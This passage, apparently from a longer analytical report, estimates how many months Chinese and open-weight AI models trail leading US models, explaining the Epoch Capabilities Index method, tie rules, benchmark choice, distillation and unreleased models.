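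The 0.76 H100e figure may still overstate the 910C's performance. Tom's Hardware's *DeepSeek research suggests Huawei's Ascend 910C delivers 60% of Nvidia H100 inference* reports a lower figure of 0.60 from DeepSeek's researchers and names long training runs as the chip's weak point. At that figure, Horinger would have about 64,000 H100e, or less than 6% of Colossus 2. Similarly, CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, found that only 75% of the older 910B's theoretical gain over the first Ascend 910 came from better hardware performance.

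The correction is small for China as a whole. Huawei had sold 907,000 of its 910C chips by March 2026. Counting each one as 0.60 H100e instead of 0.76 removes about 145,000 H100e, or 0.7% of 20 million. Uncertainty about smuggling affects the estimate much more.

Software could further reduce what these chips deliver, though experts disagree about how good it is. Epoch AI describes the software for Chinese chips as bug-prone and unstable, and expects Chinese developers to prefer Western chips for training when they can get them. Shan and Patel (2026), in *The Huawei-DeepSeek Symbiosis*, call Huawei's software mature and expect DeepSeek to rely mainly on it by 2028 or even 2027. DeepSeek's plans suggest that the doubts about training are justified for now. TechNode (2026) reported in September that the company intends to install at least 160,000 of Huawei's newer Ascend 950DT chips for inference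 and train on other hardware for the time being.

### The rest of the world

All countries other than the US and China together have about 18% of the world's AI computing power by the customs method and about 10% of the known clusters. Germany, Japan and France have long had some of the most powerful scientific supercomputers but play only a marginal role in AI. If no third country has more AI computing power than China, the effective number of countries by the customs shares is between 1.8 and 1.9, however the remaining 18% is divided.

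The Gulf states had the largest plans in Epoch AI's cluster database in May 2025. The United Arab Emirates and the US had announced a 5-gigawatt campus in Abu Dhabi. Epoch AI's very rough estimate for the campus's second phase, planned for 2030, is 20 million H100e, as much as the world had at the end of 2025. The Emirati company G42 would build the campus and operate it with American companies, and OpenAI planned to use 1 gigawatt. If the plan goes ahead, the UAE's share by location could rise sharply while its share by user rises much less. Saudi Arabia's state-backed company Humain planned to start with 18,000 Nvidia chips, equivalent to about 0.2% of the world's computing power at the end of 2025.

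Europe's largest planned site in the database was a 1-gigawatt campus in France with up to 500,000 chips, with the French developer Mistral listed as the user. Many of these projects were only announcements, and some will be finished late or never built.

### National share and capability

At the end of 2025, China had about 1.8 million H100e, including a median estimate of smuggled chips, and OpenAI alone was using 1.74 million. But the best Chinese models stay within months of the best American ones. A country's total computing power is therefore a poor predictor of how good its best model is.

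One reason is that a single training run needs only a small part of a country's chips. If China's six leading AI firms split half of its 1.8 million H100e equally, each would have 150,000, a quarter of what SpaceXAI was using. With 16-bit numbers and 40% utilization, 150,000 H100e could perform 10^26 FLOP in about 20 days. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 needed less than 10^26 FLOP. Even the largest known run, at 5 × 10^26 FLOP, would take about 100 days, although chips at several sites would have to work together on it, and Huawei's chips would run slower than their ratings.

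Chinese developers can also distill American models. The chips they smuggle or rent are mostly the Nvidia chips they prefer for training, so these chips may contribute more to China's best models than their share of the country's computing power suggests.

A small national share is a bigger handicap in work that uses chips all year. Chinese developers can run fewer experiments and serve fewer customers, and Shan and Patel write that DeepSeek cannot buy the compute it needs. China's six leading AI firms earn about 10% as much AI revenue as OpenAI and Anthropic combined, according to Epoch AI's October 2026 research. Export controls, weaker demand and lower prices could each explain part of that gap, so the revenue figure does not show how much a chip shortage contributes.

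## Measuring how many months followers trail the leaders

Measuring how many months the best Chinese models trail the best American ones requires a score that stays comparable from year to year, the date each model reached its score, and a rule for deciding when a follower has caught up. On the same data, open-weight models are four months behind under one rule and six months behind under another.

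### One scale for many benchmarks

No single benchmark stays useful long enough to measure the lag over several years. Early models score near zero on hard tests, later ones score near 100% on easy tests, and developers often report results on different tests. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines many benchmarks into one score. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) describes its method, which resembles item response theory, a technique examiners developed to compare students who had taken different exams.

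The method gives each model one number, its capability, and each benchmark two, its difficulty and its slope. They combine as follows:

Expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−slope × (capability − difficulty)))

A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. The slope sets how quickly the expected score rises with capability.

Epoch AI gives the example of WeirdML, which tests machine-learning programming, and ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles. Both have a difficulty of 145.4, but WeirdML's slope is 0.08 and ARC-AGI's is 0.21. A model with an ECI of 150 should score 59% on WeirdML and 72% on ARC-AGI. If one model took only WeirdML and scored 59%, and another took only ARC-AGI and scored 72%, the two would be equally capable on this evidence, despite their different scores.

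A computer searches for the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that together best fit the whole table of scores. Models that took several benchmarks make it possible to compare the benchmarks' difficulty. If they did worse on one test than on another, the first is treated as harder, and a model that took only that test gets credit for its difficulty. Epoch AI scores a model only if at least four of its results fall between 10% and 90%, because results near 0% or 100% give little information about its capability.

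A benchmark's slope also affects how much luck can distort a model's ECI score. Near the middle of the range, one more ECI point raises a model's expected score by about 2 percentage points on WeirdML and about 5 on ARC-AGI. A model that gained 5 percentage points by luck would look about 2.5 ECI points better if judged on WeirdML alone, but only about one point better if judged on ARC-AGI alone. Using many benchmarks averages out much of this luck.

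The fit produces scores on an arbitrary scale, which Epoch AI rescales linearly so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, scores 130 and GPT-5, from August 2025, scores 150. Because these two scores are fixed, they have no margin of error, and every other model's interval shows the uncertainty in its position relative to them. Epoch AI stresses that a score means nothing by itself. Differences between scores are meaningful, because ten extra points multiply the odds of success on a given benchmark by the same factor anywhere on the scale.

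### From scores to a lag

The analyst lists every model with its score and release date, then plots the best score to date for the leaders and for the followers. Each line stays flat until a new model sets a record. For each record the followers set, the analyst finds the date the leaders first reached that score. The lag is the time between the two dates.

Moonshot's Kimi K3, which Tunguz describes as an open-weight model with 2.8 trillion parameters, came out on 16 July 2026. It has an ECI of 157.3 in the scores Epoch AI used on 1 September. OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Codex had reached 156.2 on 5 February, and its GPT-5.4 Pro reached 158.6 on 5 March. The leaders therefore first reached Kimi K3's level on 5 March, so Kimi K3 trails them by 133 days, or 4.4 months.

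On 16 July the leader was Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 at 162.5, so the capability gap was 5.2 points. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) separates the lag from the gap in the same way for Z.ai's GLM-5.2. On the Artificial Analysis index, GLM-5.2 matched a model from 3.4 months earlier but scored nine points below Claude Fable 5.

The gap in points is more sensitive than the lag in months to changes in the index. Epoch AI refits the ECI as new results arrive, so old scores change. GPT-5.5 Pro was 7.8 points ahead of Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 in the May 2026 scores and 10.7 points ahead in the September scores. Kimi K2.6's lag on its release date was 5.0 months in both sets of scores, because both place it between GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro. Analysts who quote a gap should therefore give the date of the scores as well as the date of the models.

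### Epoch AI's estimates

The table compares three of Epoch AI's estimates of the lag on the ECI, each of which uses a different method.

| Followers | Period | Average lag | Average gap | When a follower has caught up | Averaged over |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open-weight models | January 2023 to October 2025 | 3.5 months (90% interval 1.1–5.3) | 7 points (0–14) | The difference is not statistically significant | Score levels |
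| Open-weight models | 1 January to 28 May 2026 | 4 months | 8 points (7–11) | It scores higher in at least 5% of refits | Days |
| Chinese models | 2023 to December 2025 | 7 months (lowest 4, highest 14) | Not given | Its score is within 1 point | Days |

Epoch AI summarized the first result as "3 months" and described the second as slightly larger. The difference is not good evidence that open-weight models fell further behind, because four months is well inside the earlier interval and the two estimates use different periods and different averages.

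For the US–China comparison, Epoch AI took the best Chinese model on each day and calculated how long ago an American model had first surpassed its level. The longest lag, 14 months, ended in May 2024, when a Chinese model matched GPT-4 for the first time. At the time of the analysis, no Chinese model had matched OpenAI's o3, which was released in April 2025.

Epoch AI remarked that the Chinese lag closely resembles the open-weight lag, since nearly all leading Chinese models are open-weight, yet the Chinese lag averages 7 months and the open-weight lag 3.5. The averages differ partly because Meta's Llama models, which were among the best open-weight models in 2023 and 2024, shortened only the open-weight lag. The averaging method also matters, because the long wait for a Chinese model to match GPT-4 covered many days but few points, so it has more weight in an average over days than in an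 average over score levels.

By the same US–China rule and the September 2026 scores, Chinese models trailed by an average of 6.0 months from 1 January to 13 August 2026, with the lag ranging from 4.4 to 7.7 months. This average is slightly shorter than the earlier one, and the lag had none of the extremes seen in 2023 and 2024.

All these figures describe general capability. Open-weight models trailed by 6 to 7 months in cyber skills in October 2026, and by about 7 months on a test of visual reasoning about furniture assembly in September, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*.

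### Why eight points does not equal four months

The lag and the gap should agree with each other. Draw the leaders' and followers' best scores against time. The area between the two lines is the same whether one cuts it into vertical slices, each a gap on one day, or horizontal slices, each a lag at one level. Therefore, over the same area,

Average gap = average lag × the leaders' rate of progress

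Since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models (which work through a problem at length before answering), the leading score has risen by about 14 points a year. At that rate, the 8-point gap of early 2026 corresponds to a lag of 6.9 months, but Epoch AI reports a lag of four months.

Most of the difference comes from the rule for deciding when a follower has caught up. Epoch AI resampled the benchmark results and refitted the index many times. It counted a follower as level with an earlier leader if the follower scored higher in at least 5% of the refits, even if it scored lower in the rest.

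Kimi K3 shows the effect. It scored 1.2 points below GPT-5.4 Pro, with a 90% interval of 154.7–159.7 against GPT-5.4 Pro's 156.1–161.2. The 5% rule would almost certainly treat them as level. The lag would then be counted from 23 April, when OpenAI released GPT-5.5 Pro, and would fall from 4.4 months to 2.8, although the score gap would still be 5.2 points.

This rule can only shorten the lag, and does so most when the scores are noisy. In its October 2025 analysis, Epoch AI rated Llama 3.1 405B as level with Claude 3.5 Sonnet until OpenAI released o1-mini in September 2024, so the lag was zero during those weeks even though Llama scored two points lower.

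Epoch AI reports that the lag for early 2026 would be six months if the open-weight model had to score strictly higher, which accounts for two of the three missing months. Recalculating the daily figures from the scores published with the May analysis gives a gap of 8.1 points and a lag of about seven months under the same rule, which leaves one month unexplained.

The seven-month figure is also uncertain, because the 14-point rate comes from the September scores. In the May scores, the leaders gained only about 12 points a year between o1 in December 2024 and GPT-5.5 Pro in April 2026, so 8 points corresponds to nearly eight months. The formula is exact only for a lag averaged over score levels, and Epoch AI averaged over days, which could explain a discrepancy of this size.

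The mismatch is larger in the October 2025 figures. Between GPT-4 in March 2023 and GPT-5 in August 2025, the leading score rose by about 10 points a year. At that rate, the average gap of 7 points equals more than eight months, but the reported lag is 3.5 months. The rule for ties would again explain some of the difference, but Epoch AI gives no strict version for that period, so the published figures don't show how much.

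Converting points to months with a single rate is risky. Epoch AI found that the leading score began to rise 90% faster in April 2024, and models without long reasoning advanced by only 6 points a year. A 7-point gap is 14 months at that older rate but six months at the rate since September 2024.

Six or seven months is the better central estimate of how far open-weight models trailed the leaders on the ECI in early 2026. Four months is closer to a lower bound, because it counts only the time for which the leaders have been clearly ahead. Both figures probably understate the lag, since open-weight models tend to do worse on private benchmarks. They also exclude any stronger models that closed developers have not released.

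### Averages, dates and unfinished lags

A follower's lag is shortest on the day it releases a record-setting model, then grows by a day every day until its next one. Chinese models were 5.7 months behind when Moonshot released Kimi K2.5 on 27 January 2026, and 7.7 months behind by 30 March. Quoting the lag on the newest model's release date will therefore give a lower figure than averaging over the year. The lag was 4.4 months when Kimi K3 was released, while the 2026 average was 6.0 months.

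The measured lag can differ by months depending on how close two scores must be to count as a tie. On 31 March, Alibaba's Qwen 3.6 Plus scored 149.4, or 0.6 points below GPT-5. Under Epoch AI's rule, which treats scores within one point as tied, the Chinese lag fell that day from 7.7 months to 4.4. With no tolerance, it stayed near eight months for another week, until Z.ai's GLM-5.1 passed GPT-5.

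Lags are usually measured between release dates because developers seldom publish when they finished training a model. Epoch AI's data list o3 as first published on 20 December 2024 and released on 16 April 2025. Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking, from November 2025, is 6.7 months behind o3 by the release date. It is 10.5 months behind by the earlier date, if the model OpenAI announced was as good as the one it released. The release date is right for judging what customers could use, but the earlier date is better for judging who can build what. The true lag is probably longer than the published one whenever leaders hold models back for longer than followers do.

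Levels that no follower has reached yet cause a subtler error. The table shows the Chinese lag at every second point on the scale, using the September scores and stopping at 13 August 2026.

| ECI level | First American model | First Chinese model | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | GPT-5, 7 August 2025 | GLM-5.1, 7 April 2026 | 8.0 |
| 152 | Gemini 3 Pro, 18 November 2025 | Qwen3.7-Max, 19 May 2026 | 6.0 |
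| 154 | GPT-5.2 Pro, 11 December 2025 | Kimi K3, 16 July 2026 | 7.1 |
| 156 | GPT-5.3 Codex, 5 February 2026 | Kimi K3, 16 July 2026 | 5.3 |
| 158 | GPT-5.4 Pro, 5 March 2026 | None yet | At least 5.3 |
| 160 | GPT-5.5 Pro, 23 April 2026 | None yet | At least 3.7 |
| 162 | Claude Fable 5, 9 June 2026 | None yet | At least 2.1 |

The four finished lags average 6.6 months. Counting the last three rows as finished would wrongly lower the average to 5.4. *How far behind are open models?* marks such levels as pending and leaves them out of its estimates, which is better but still biases the estimates downward, because short lags finish first. The lag at 156 could not have come out above 6.2 months, since the data stop 6.2 months after an American model reached that level. The apparent fall from 8.0 months to 5.3 is therefore partly an artifact of when the data end. Survival analysis, which medical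 statisticians use when some patients are still alive at the end of a trial, would treat the last three rows as minimum values.

### Lags among the American developers

Epoch AI's US–China comparison treats all American developers as one leader, so it measures a Chinese model against the best American model at the time. Kimi K3 was 4.4 months behind both this combined leader and OpenAI. It was only 1.6 months behind Anthropic, which first passed Kimi K3's score with Claude Opus 4.8 on 28 May, and ahead of every Google model in the data. The combined leader is the right comparison for questions about countries but can mislead in questions about companies.

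Any developer can be the follower in this method. The table compares each company's best score on 13 August 2026 with the leader's. The last column gives the time since any developer first scored higher than that company's best, with no allowance for ties.

| Developer | Best model | ECI (90% interval) | Gap in points | Months behind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5 | 162.5 (159.3–165.8) | 0 | 0 |
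| OpenAI | GPT-5.5 Pro | 161.7 (159.0–164.9) | 0.8 | 2.1 |
| Moonshot | Kimi K3 | 157.3 (154.7–159.7) | 5.2 | 5.3 |
| Google | Gemini 3.7 Flash | 157.1 (155.2–159.6) | 5.4 | 5.3 |
| Alibaba | Qwen 3.8 Max | 156.4 (154.6–158.3) | 6.1 | 5.3 |
| SpaceXAI | Grok 4.6 | 156.2 (154.5–158.3) | 6.3 | 6.2 |
| DeepSeek | V4 Pro 0813 | 155.2 (153.5–157.2) | 7.3 | 6.2 |
| Meta | Muse Spark 1.2 | 155.2 (153.4–157.8) | 7.3 | 6.2 |
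| Z.ai | GLM-5.2 | 152.0 (150.2–154.0) | 10.5 | 8.8 |

Anthropic and OpenAI were statistically tied, with the other seven developers some way behind. Ranking among those seven had little to do with nationality. The Chinese developers Moonshot and Alibaba were level with Google, and DeepSeek, also Chinese, was level with Meta. Their ranking is uncertain because most of their intervals overlap.

Such a table goes out of date quickly. Google's best model in August was from its smaller Flash line, but by late October its Gemini 4 Argon was third on the Artificial Analysis index, ahead of every Chinese model.

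Individual models have rarely led for long. Epoch AI found that GPT-4 led the ECI for about a year from March 2023, and that the next-longest lead, by o1, lasted just over three months. The lead changed hands between developers less often than between models, because OpenAI often replaced its own leading model. Of the 13 models that took the lead between September 2024 and June 2026, OpenAI made ten, Google two and Anthropic one. Google's two leads lasted 16 and 23 days, while OpenAI once held first place for seven months with four successive models. Until Claude Fable 5, the lag between the leading American developers was mostly the time the others took to catch up with OpenAI. For Anthropic's main releases in the first five months of 2026, that was two to three months.

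## Why published estimates of the lag disagree

On the ECI, the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by four to seven months in early 2026, depending on how ties are treated. Other estimates from the same year range from no lag to ten months. They cover different models on different dates, which explains some of the spread, but the choice of tests explains more. For one Chinese model, Z.ai's GLM-5.2, published results imply lags from under three weeks to seven months.

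### The main estimates of 2026

The longest official estimate comes from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, now called CAISSI), a US government testing center within the standards agency NIST. In April 2026, it tested DeepSeek V4 Pro and estimated that the model was about eight months behind the American frontier, level with GPT-5 (CAISI, 2026).

CAISI used nine benchmarks covering cyber, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics. Two are not public: PortBench, in which a model rewrites a command-line program in another programming language, and a part of the ARC-AGI-2 puzzle set that few outsiders have seen. CAISI combined the results using a simpler version of the ECI's method that estimates a difficulty for each task but no slope, and it gave each of the five fields equal weight. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260.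 Every 400 points multiplies the odds of solving a task by ten, so GPT-5.5's odds were about 14 times as high.

CAISI tested GLM-5.2 soon after its release on 16 June. Its *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) found the model level with GPT-5.2, from December 2025, a lag of about six months. In cyber skills alone, GLM-5.2 matched Claude Opus 4.6, from February, a lag of about four months.

A 2026 study of 17 benchmarks divided each benchmark into score levels, usually 5 percentage points apart, and measured how long after the first closed model an open-weight model reached each level. For example, OpenAI's o1-preview reached several levels in September 2024, and DeepSeek-R1 reached them 4.3 months later. Across about 110 such comparisons, open-weight models were 4 to 6 months behind on the nine public benchmarks and 8 to 10 months behind on the eight private ones.

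The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) measured only cyber skills. In July 2026, its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimated that GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro were 4 to 7 months behind the frontier, compared with 6 to 10 months for open-weight models from most of 2025. Epoch AI's cyber index gave a lag of 6 to 7 months in October. Stanford University's AI Index, a yearly survey of the field, gave the gap as a percentage instead of in months, with the best American model 2.7% ahead of the best Chinese one on a public leaderboard.

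Most of these testers examined GLM-5.2, so its results show how much the lag depends on the test.

| Test of GLM-5.2 | American model at a similar level | Lag on 16 June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Z.ai's own coding results | Between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 | Under 3 weeks |
| Artificial Analysis index | A model from March 2026 | 3.4 months |
| Short cyber tasks (AISI) | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| Cyber benchmarks (CAISI) | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
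| All fields (CAISI) | GPT-5.2 | 6 months |
| Simulated network attacks (AISI) | Claude Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 months |
| ECI, September scores | Gemini 3 Pro | 7 months |

### Public tests that developers can train toward

A developer can prepare for a public test. Questions and answers leak into the training data, and even a developer that filters them out can train its model on similar tasks and keep the changes that raise the score. A test with private questions allows much less of this.

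On the benchmarks DeepSeek chose to report, V4 Pro looked about as capable as GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, which were then about two months old. In CAISI's own tests, the lag was eight months. The size of the lag depends on the tests used. V4 Pro scored 74% to Claude Opus 4.6's 79% on SWE-Bench Verified, a public set of software problems, but 44% to 60% on PortBench, a non-public software test.

Z.ai placed GLM-5.2 between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 on standard coding benchmarks, but the model scored 42% on PortBench, compared with 61% for Opus 4.8.

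According to Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026), Chinese developers focus slightly more on benchmark scores than American closed developers do, because raising money and winning users depend on appearing to keep up. The article also argues that closed models tend to be more robust than open-weight models with the same scores.

The 17-benchmark study nevertheless probably exaggerates the effect of secrecy, because its private tests differ from its public ones in other ways that would also lengthen the measured lag. All three of its reasoning benchmarks are private, so the longer lag on private tests could partly reflect a weakness in reasoning. To protect private questions, testers often run open-weight models through outside hosting companies, and a badly configured host lowers the score. Some of the private tests were also not fully private. OpenAI had access to FrontierMath,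 a set of hard mathematics problems, and ARC-AGI's questions had passed through closed developers' systems.

### The choice of domain

How far a model lags can depend on the subject tested. When CAISI tested Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking in November 2025, the model scored 93% on problems from a high school mathematics tournament, slightly above GPT-5, which was three months old. On Cybench, a set of hacking challenges, it scored 40%, compared with 73.5% for GPT-5 and 47% for Claude Opus 4, which was more than five months old. Kimi K2 Thinking was therefore at most three months behind in mathematics and at least five months behind in hacking.

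Results also differ between kinds of cyber test. AISI used 70 short tasks, each testing a specific skill, and simulated networks that a model must attack from start to finish without help. DeepSeek V4 Pro was five months behind on the short tasks. On the simulated corporate network, where the attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours, it did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, a seven-month-old model that was not at the cyber frontier. AISI treats the simulations as weaker evidence because it has only a few. It also can't tell whether a model that gets stuck lacks hacking skill or the ability to follow a long plan.

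It is unclear whether followers lag further behind in cyber than in general capability. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 was four months behind the leaders in cyber and six months behind overall. Epoch AI estimated a longer lag in cyber (six to seven months) than in general capability (four months), although the rule for ties may account for most of that difference.

Anyone who combines tests into an index also chooses how much each domain counts. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, scaling01 (2026) calculated that agent tasks and short coding problems made up 58% of the Artificial Analysis index in July, and argued that the index measures everyday usefulness better than general capability. The index's October revision alone widened Kimi K3.1 Pro's gap to Claude Opus 5.5 from 3 points to 12.

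Estimates also differ because benchmarks become outdated. SemiAnalysis argued in August 2026 that one fixed set of benchmarks gives a misleading history, because each benchmark suits only its own era. It therefore compared models on four tests per era and scored them relative to the era's best result. By this method, DeepSeek V3 (94.1) roughly matched GPT-4o (95.5) in December 2024, seven months after GPT-4o's release. That lag is twice the 3.5-month average on the ECI from January 2023 to October 2025.

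### User votes and graded tasks

Stanford's 2.7% comes from a leaderboard run by Arena, a website where people type a request, compare answers from two unnamed models, and vote for the better one. Arena turns the votes into scores on the scale used for chess ratings, where a 400-point lead means ten-to-one odds of winning a vote.

A percentage lead in Arena scores means very little. If the leader scores 1,500, a 2.7% lead is about 40 points, which means that voters prefer the leader's answer 56% of the time. Adding 1,000 points to every model's score would shrink the percentage lead to 1.6% without changing how people vote. The 56% is the meaningful figure, and it is a small advantage.

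A model can have a small lead in votes and a large one on graded tasks. Every leading model can easily handle most requests that people type, so voters often choose by style, layout or tone. A graded task has a right answer or requires a working program, and testers can make it as hard as they like. On CAISI's scale, which uses the same 400-point rule as Arena's, GPT-5.5 led DeepSeek V4 Pro by 460 points. Votes are good evidence of which model people like, and customers choose partly on that basis, but they are weak evidence of a lag on the hardest work.

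### Distillation

A follower that trains on a leader's answers can catch up on a test without being able to invent the next model. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* reports that Anthropic has accused Moonshot and other Chinese developers of doing this on an industrial scale, with millions of exchanges. Moonshot attributes Kimi K3's gains to its own changes to the model's design and training, according to *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？* (佘, 2026).

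A model distilled from a stronger one will do best on the kinds of question its developer put to the stronger model. If those questions resemble the benchmarks, the measured lag will be shorter than the lag on unfamiliar work. The measured lag also depends on the follower's access to the leader's models, so it can't show how far behind the follower would be without that access.

Nobody knows how much of the catching up comes from distillation. scaling01 noticed that Chinese developers' scores had risen faster than American developers' since autumn 2025, and suggested that this could be due to distillation, luck, or following being easier than leading. A better test came in summer 2026, when American companies strengthened their defenses against distillation. Chinese developers released little of note for two months, which skeptics took as confirmation that they relied on distillation. Then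 Kimi K3.1 Pro came out in October with large gains, and 佘 calls it a direct counterexample to the idea that Chinese models depend entirely on distillation.

It contradicts little beyond the word "entirely". Moonshot could have collected data before the defenses improved. Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, also describes the model as Kimi K3 with much more reinforcement learning, so the model isn't evidence of what Moonshot could build from scratch without access to American models. Interconnects argues that distillation helps but is "not a panacea", and expects that restricting it will not decide the balance between open and closed models.

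The Decoder linked Kimi K3's poor cyber results to the distillation allegations. One possible mechanism is that American models refuse many hacking requests, which leaves distillers less to copy. But CAISI found GLM-5.2 closer to the leaders in cyber than overall, which is evidence against this mechanism.

### The Kimi K3 episode

Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026. The next day, Axios wrote that "America's commanding lead in advanced AI is gone." It based this on Arena's rankings, where Kimi K3 had beaten Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol at building web pages and finished ahead of Claude Opus 4.8 in general text. *Why China's open-weight AI model Kimi K3 is sparking anxiety* (Shen, 2026) cites analysts who thought the model could narrow the American lead within "weeks".

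Moonshot's own results for Kimi K3 also looked strong. It published results on 35 benchmarks, and according to scaling01, the model beat Claude Opus 4.8 on 30 of them, GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Claude Fable 5 on 12. But 24 of the 35 tested vision or agent tasks. None tested cyber skills, biology, chemistry or long documents, and there was little serious mathematics.

Over the next few weeks, other tests gave a range of lags. On the Artificial Analysis index, Kimi K3 scored between Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Fable 5, which put it 1.2 to 1.6 months behind. On FrontierMath it trailed GPT-5.2 Pro, which was seven months old. A preliminary ECI score put it 4.4 to 5.3 months behind, and Epoch AI's September scores confirmed the lower end of that range.

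Two government institutes, UK AISI and CAISI, tested Kimi K3's cyber skills together and published the results on 23 July, a week after the model's release. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) places Kimi K3 well below the leading American models and above GLM-5.2.

| Test | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Strongest US models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score on ExploitBench, which tests attacks on a browser engine | 24% | 32% | Not given as an average |
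| Attacks reaching full control, out of 41 | Not given | 0 | 20 on average |
| Steps completed of the 32-step network attack | 11 | 17 | 28.5 |
| Complete network attacks in ten attempts | Not given | 1 | 6 and 7 for the two best |

These cyber results are incomplete because the way Moonshot hosted the model let the institutes run only some of their tests. Kimi K3's place on their trend chart is based only on ExploitBench. Still, Kimi K3 trailed the leaders on the Artificial Analysis index, FrontierMath, the ECI and the cyber tests. The claim that the lead had vanished was true for web page design, where Kimi K3 was ahead, but not for general capability.

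Timing also made Kimi K3 look closer to the frontier. scaling01 argued in July that OpenAI and Anthropic were holding back stronger models, and that nobody would have talked about catching up if GPT-6 and Claude Fable 5.1 had been out. Both came out in September, along with Claude Opus 5.5.

Kimi K3.1 Pro has since narrowed the gap again. Raschka measures lags on the Artificial Analysis Progress Index, which uses one scale for old and new models. He counts from the day a closed model reached a score to the day an open-weight model's parameters became public. By that rule, Kimi K3 was 95 days behind and Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind. On 3 December 2026, Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 337 and the leader, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368. EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026) reports a gap of 11 to 12 points on the separate Intelligence Index. The best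 American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 175 days behind when its parameters came out on 1 December, so Chinese developers of open-weight models lead American ones by about three months.

### The dispute over CAISI's eight months

Brand and Lambert (2026), in *Latest open artifacts (#21)*, argued that most of DeepSeek V4 Pro's deficit came from three of CAISI's nine benchmarks, and that each of the three has a problem. CAISI ran only part of the hacking benchmark on V4 Pro and estimated the rest statistically. PortBench is CAISI's own, so outsiders can't check it. On ARC-AGI-2, CAISI calculated scores differently from the public leaderboard.

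In CAISI's table, V4 Pro scored 14 to 17 points below Claude Opus 4.6 on the three disputed benchmarks but beat it on four of the other six. Without the disputed three, V4 Pro would look about as good as Opus 4.6, which is less than three months older.

But the other six tests were too easy to measure the difference between GPT-5.5 and V4 Pro. GPT-5.4 mini, a small, cheap model, came within 10 points of GPT-5.5 on all six and scored 87% or more on four. On the three disputed tests, GPT-5.5 scored 33 to 39 points above V4 Pro. A lag calculated without those three tests would mostly reflect how long ago the leaders mastered high school mathematics.

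CAISI had also committed to its set of benchmarks before seeing any results, so it didn't pick the ones that made a Chinese model look bad. It checked its setup by reproducing one of DeepSeek's published scores, and it scored the American models on ARC-AGI-2 the same way. The objection to the partly estimated hacking score is harder to answer, because that benchmark was the only one in its field, so it carried a fifth of the total weight.

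Brand and Lambert also object to CAISI's test setup. CAISI gave each model a simple program for running commands and a fixed budget of tokens, while developers train their models to work inside richer tools such as Claude Code. Brand and Lambert argue that simple setups miss what models can do, and point out that programmers have used AI to move Bun, a large software project, from one programming language to another with a million changed lines. This is a good reason to distrust the absolute scores, but the effect on the lag is uncertain because a poor setup also lowers the leading models' scores. AISI thinks its own, similar setup slightly underestimates open-weight models. CAISI did adapt its setup in one way for its GLM-5.2 assessment, using Z.ai's recommended prompt for the mathematics tests, which raised the scores by 5 to 10%.

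Of the two authors, Brand thinks open models are closer to closed ones than Lambert does. The alternative they cite, the ECI, has shown open-weight models 3 to 7 months behind since early 2025. Its strict version gives a lag of 6 or 7 months for early 2026, so Epoch AI's rule for ties accounts for much of the apparent conflict between its estimate of 4 months and CAISI's of 8.

CAISI's reports are also hard to compare with each other, which is less often noticed. The lag of the best Chinese model appeared to fall from eight months in May, for DeepSeek V4 Pro, to six in July, for GLM-5.2. But the two models scored within about two points of each other on the seven non-cyber tests used for both. GLM-5.2 did better on the hacking benchmark, scoring 39% against an estimated 32% for V4 Pro. CAISI had also dropped ARC-AGI-2, one of V4 Pro's worst tests, and added ExploitBench, so some of the apparent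 two-month improvement probably comes from the change in tests.

### Models that nobody outside can test

A lag measured between release dates ignores how long each developer held its model back. The correction is

Lag between the developers' best systems = public lag + the leader's delay before release − the follower's delay before release

If the public lag is four months, and the leader holds its models for three months before release while the follower holds its for one, the real lag is six months.

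Anthropic's Mythos Preview shows how long the leader can delay a public release. Anthropic gave its employees access on 24 February 2026 and a limited group of outsiders access on 7 April. scaling01 estimated Mythos Preview's ECI score at 161 (90% interval 158 to 166), about the same as that of Claude Fable 5, which the public got on 9 June. Counting from that public release, Fable 5's level of capability was 37 days old when Kimi K3 was released at a lower level. If the February model was already as good as the one Anthropic later described, that level was 142 days old.

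The lag between public models is a lower bound on how far a released Chinese model trails the best system in existence, because the leader may have better unreleased models. Chinese developers' unreleased models don't affect this comparison.

Comparing what developers can build is different from comparing what they have released, because followers hold models back too. Moonshot offered Kimi K3.1 Pro through its own service 12 days before releasing the parameters. eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* reported that Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 in August and delayed releasing its parameters for two weeks to finish safety checks. These are only the delays that outsiders can see. Moonshot also deliberately weakened Kimi K3.1 Pro's ability to write working exploits before releasing it, according to Maier, so cyber tests of the public model will understate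 what the company can build.

scaling01 expects the leaders' delays to be longer, since American developers test more thoroughly for safety, and suggests this could add a month to the lag. That seems likely, but nobody has published the dates needed to check it, and the balance could reverse if Chinese developers start holding back their strongest models for commercial or military reasons.

### Rules for judging a new claim

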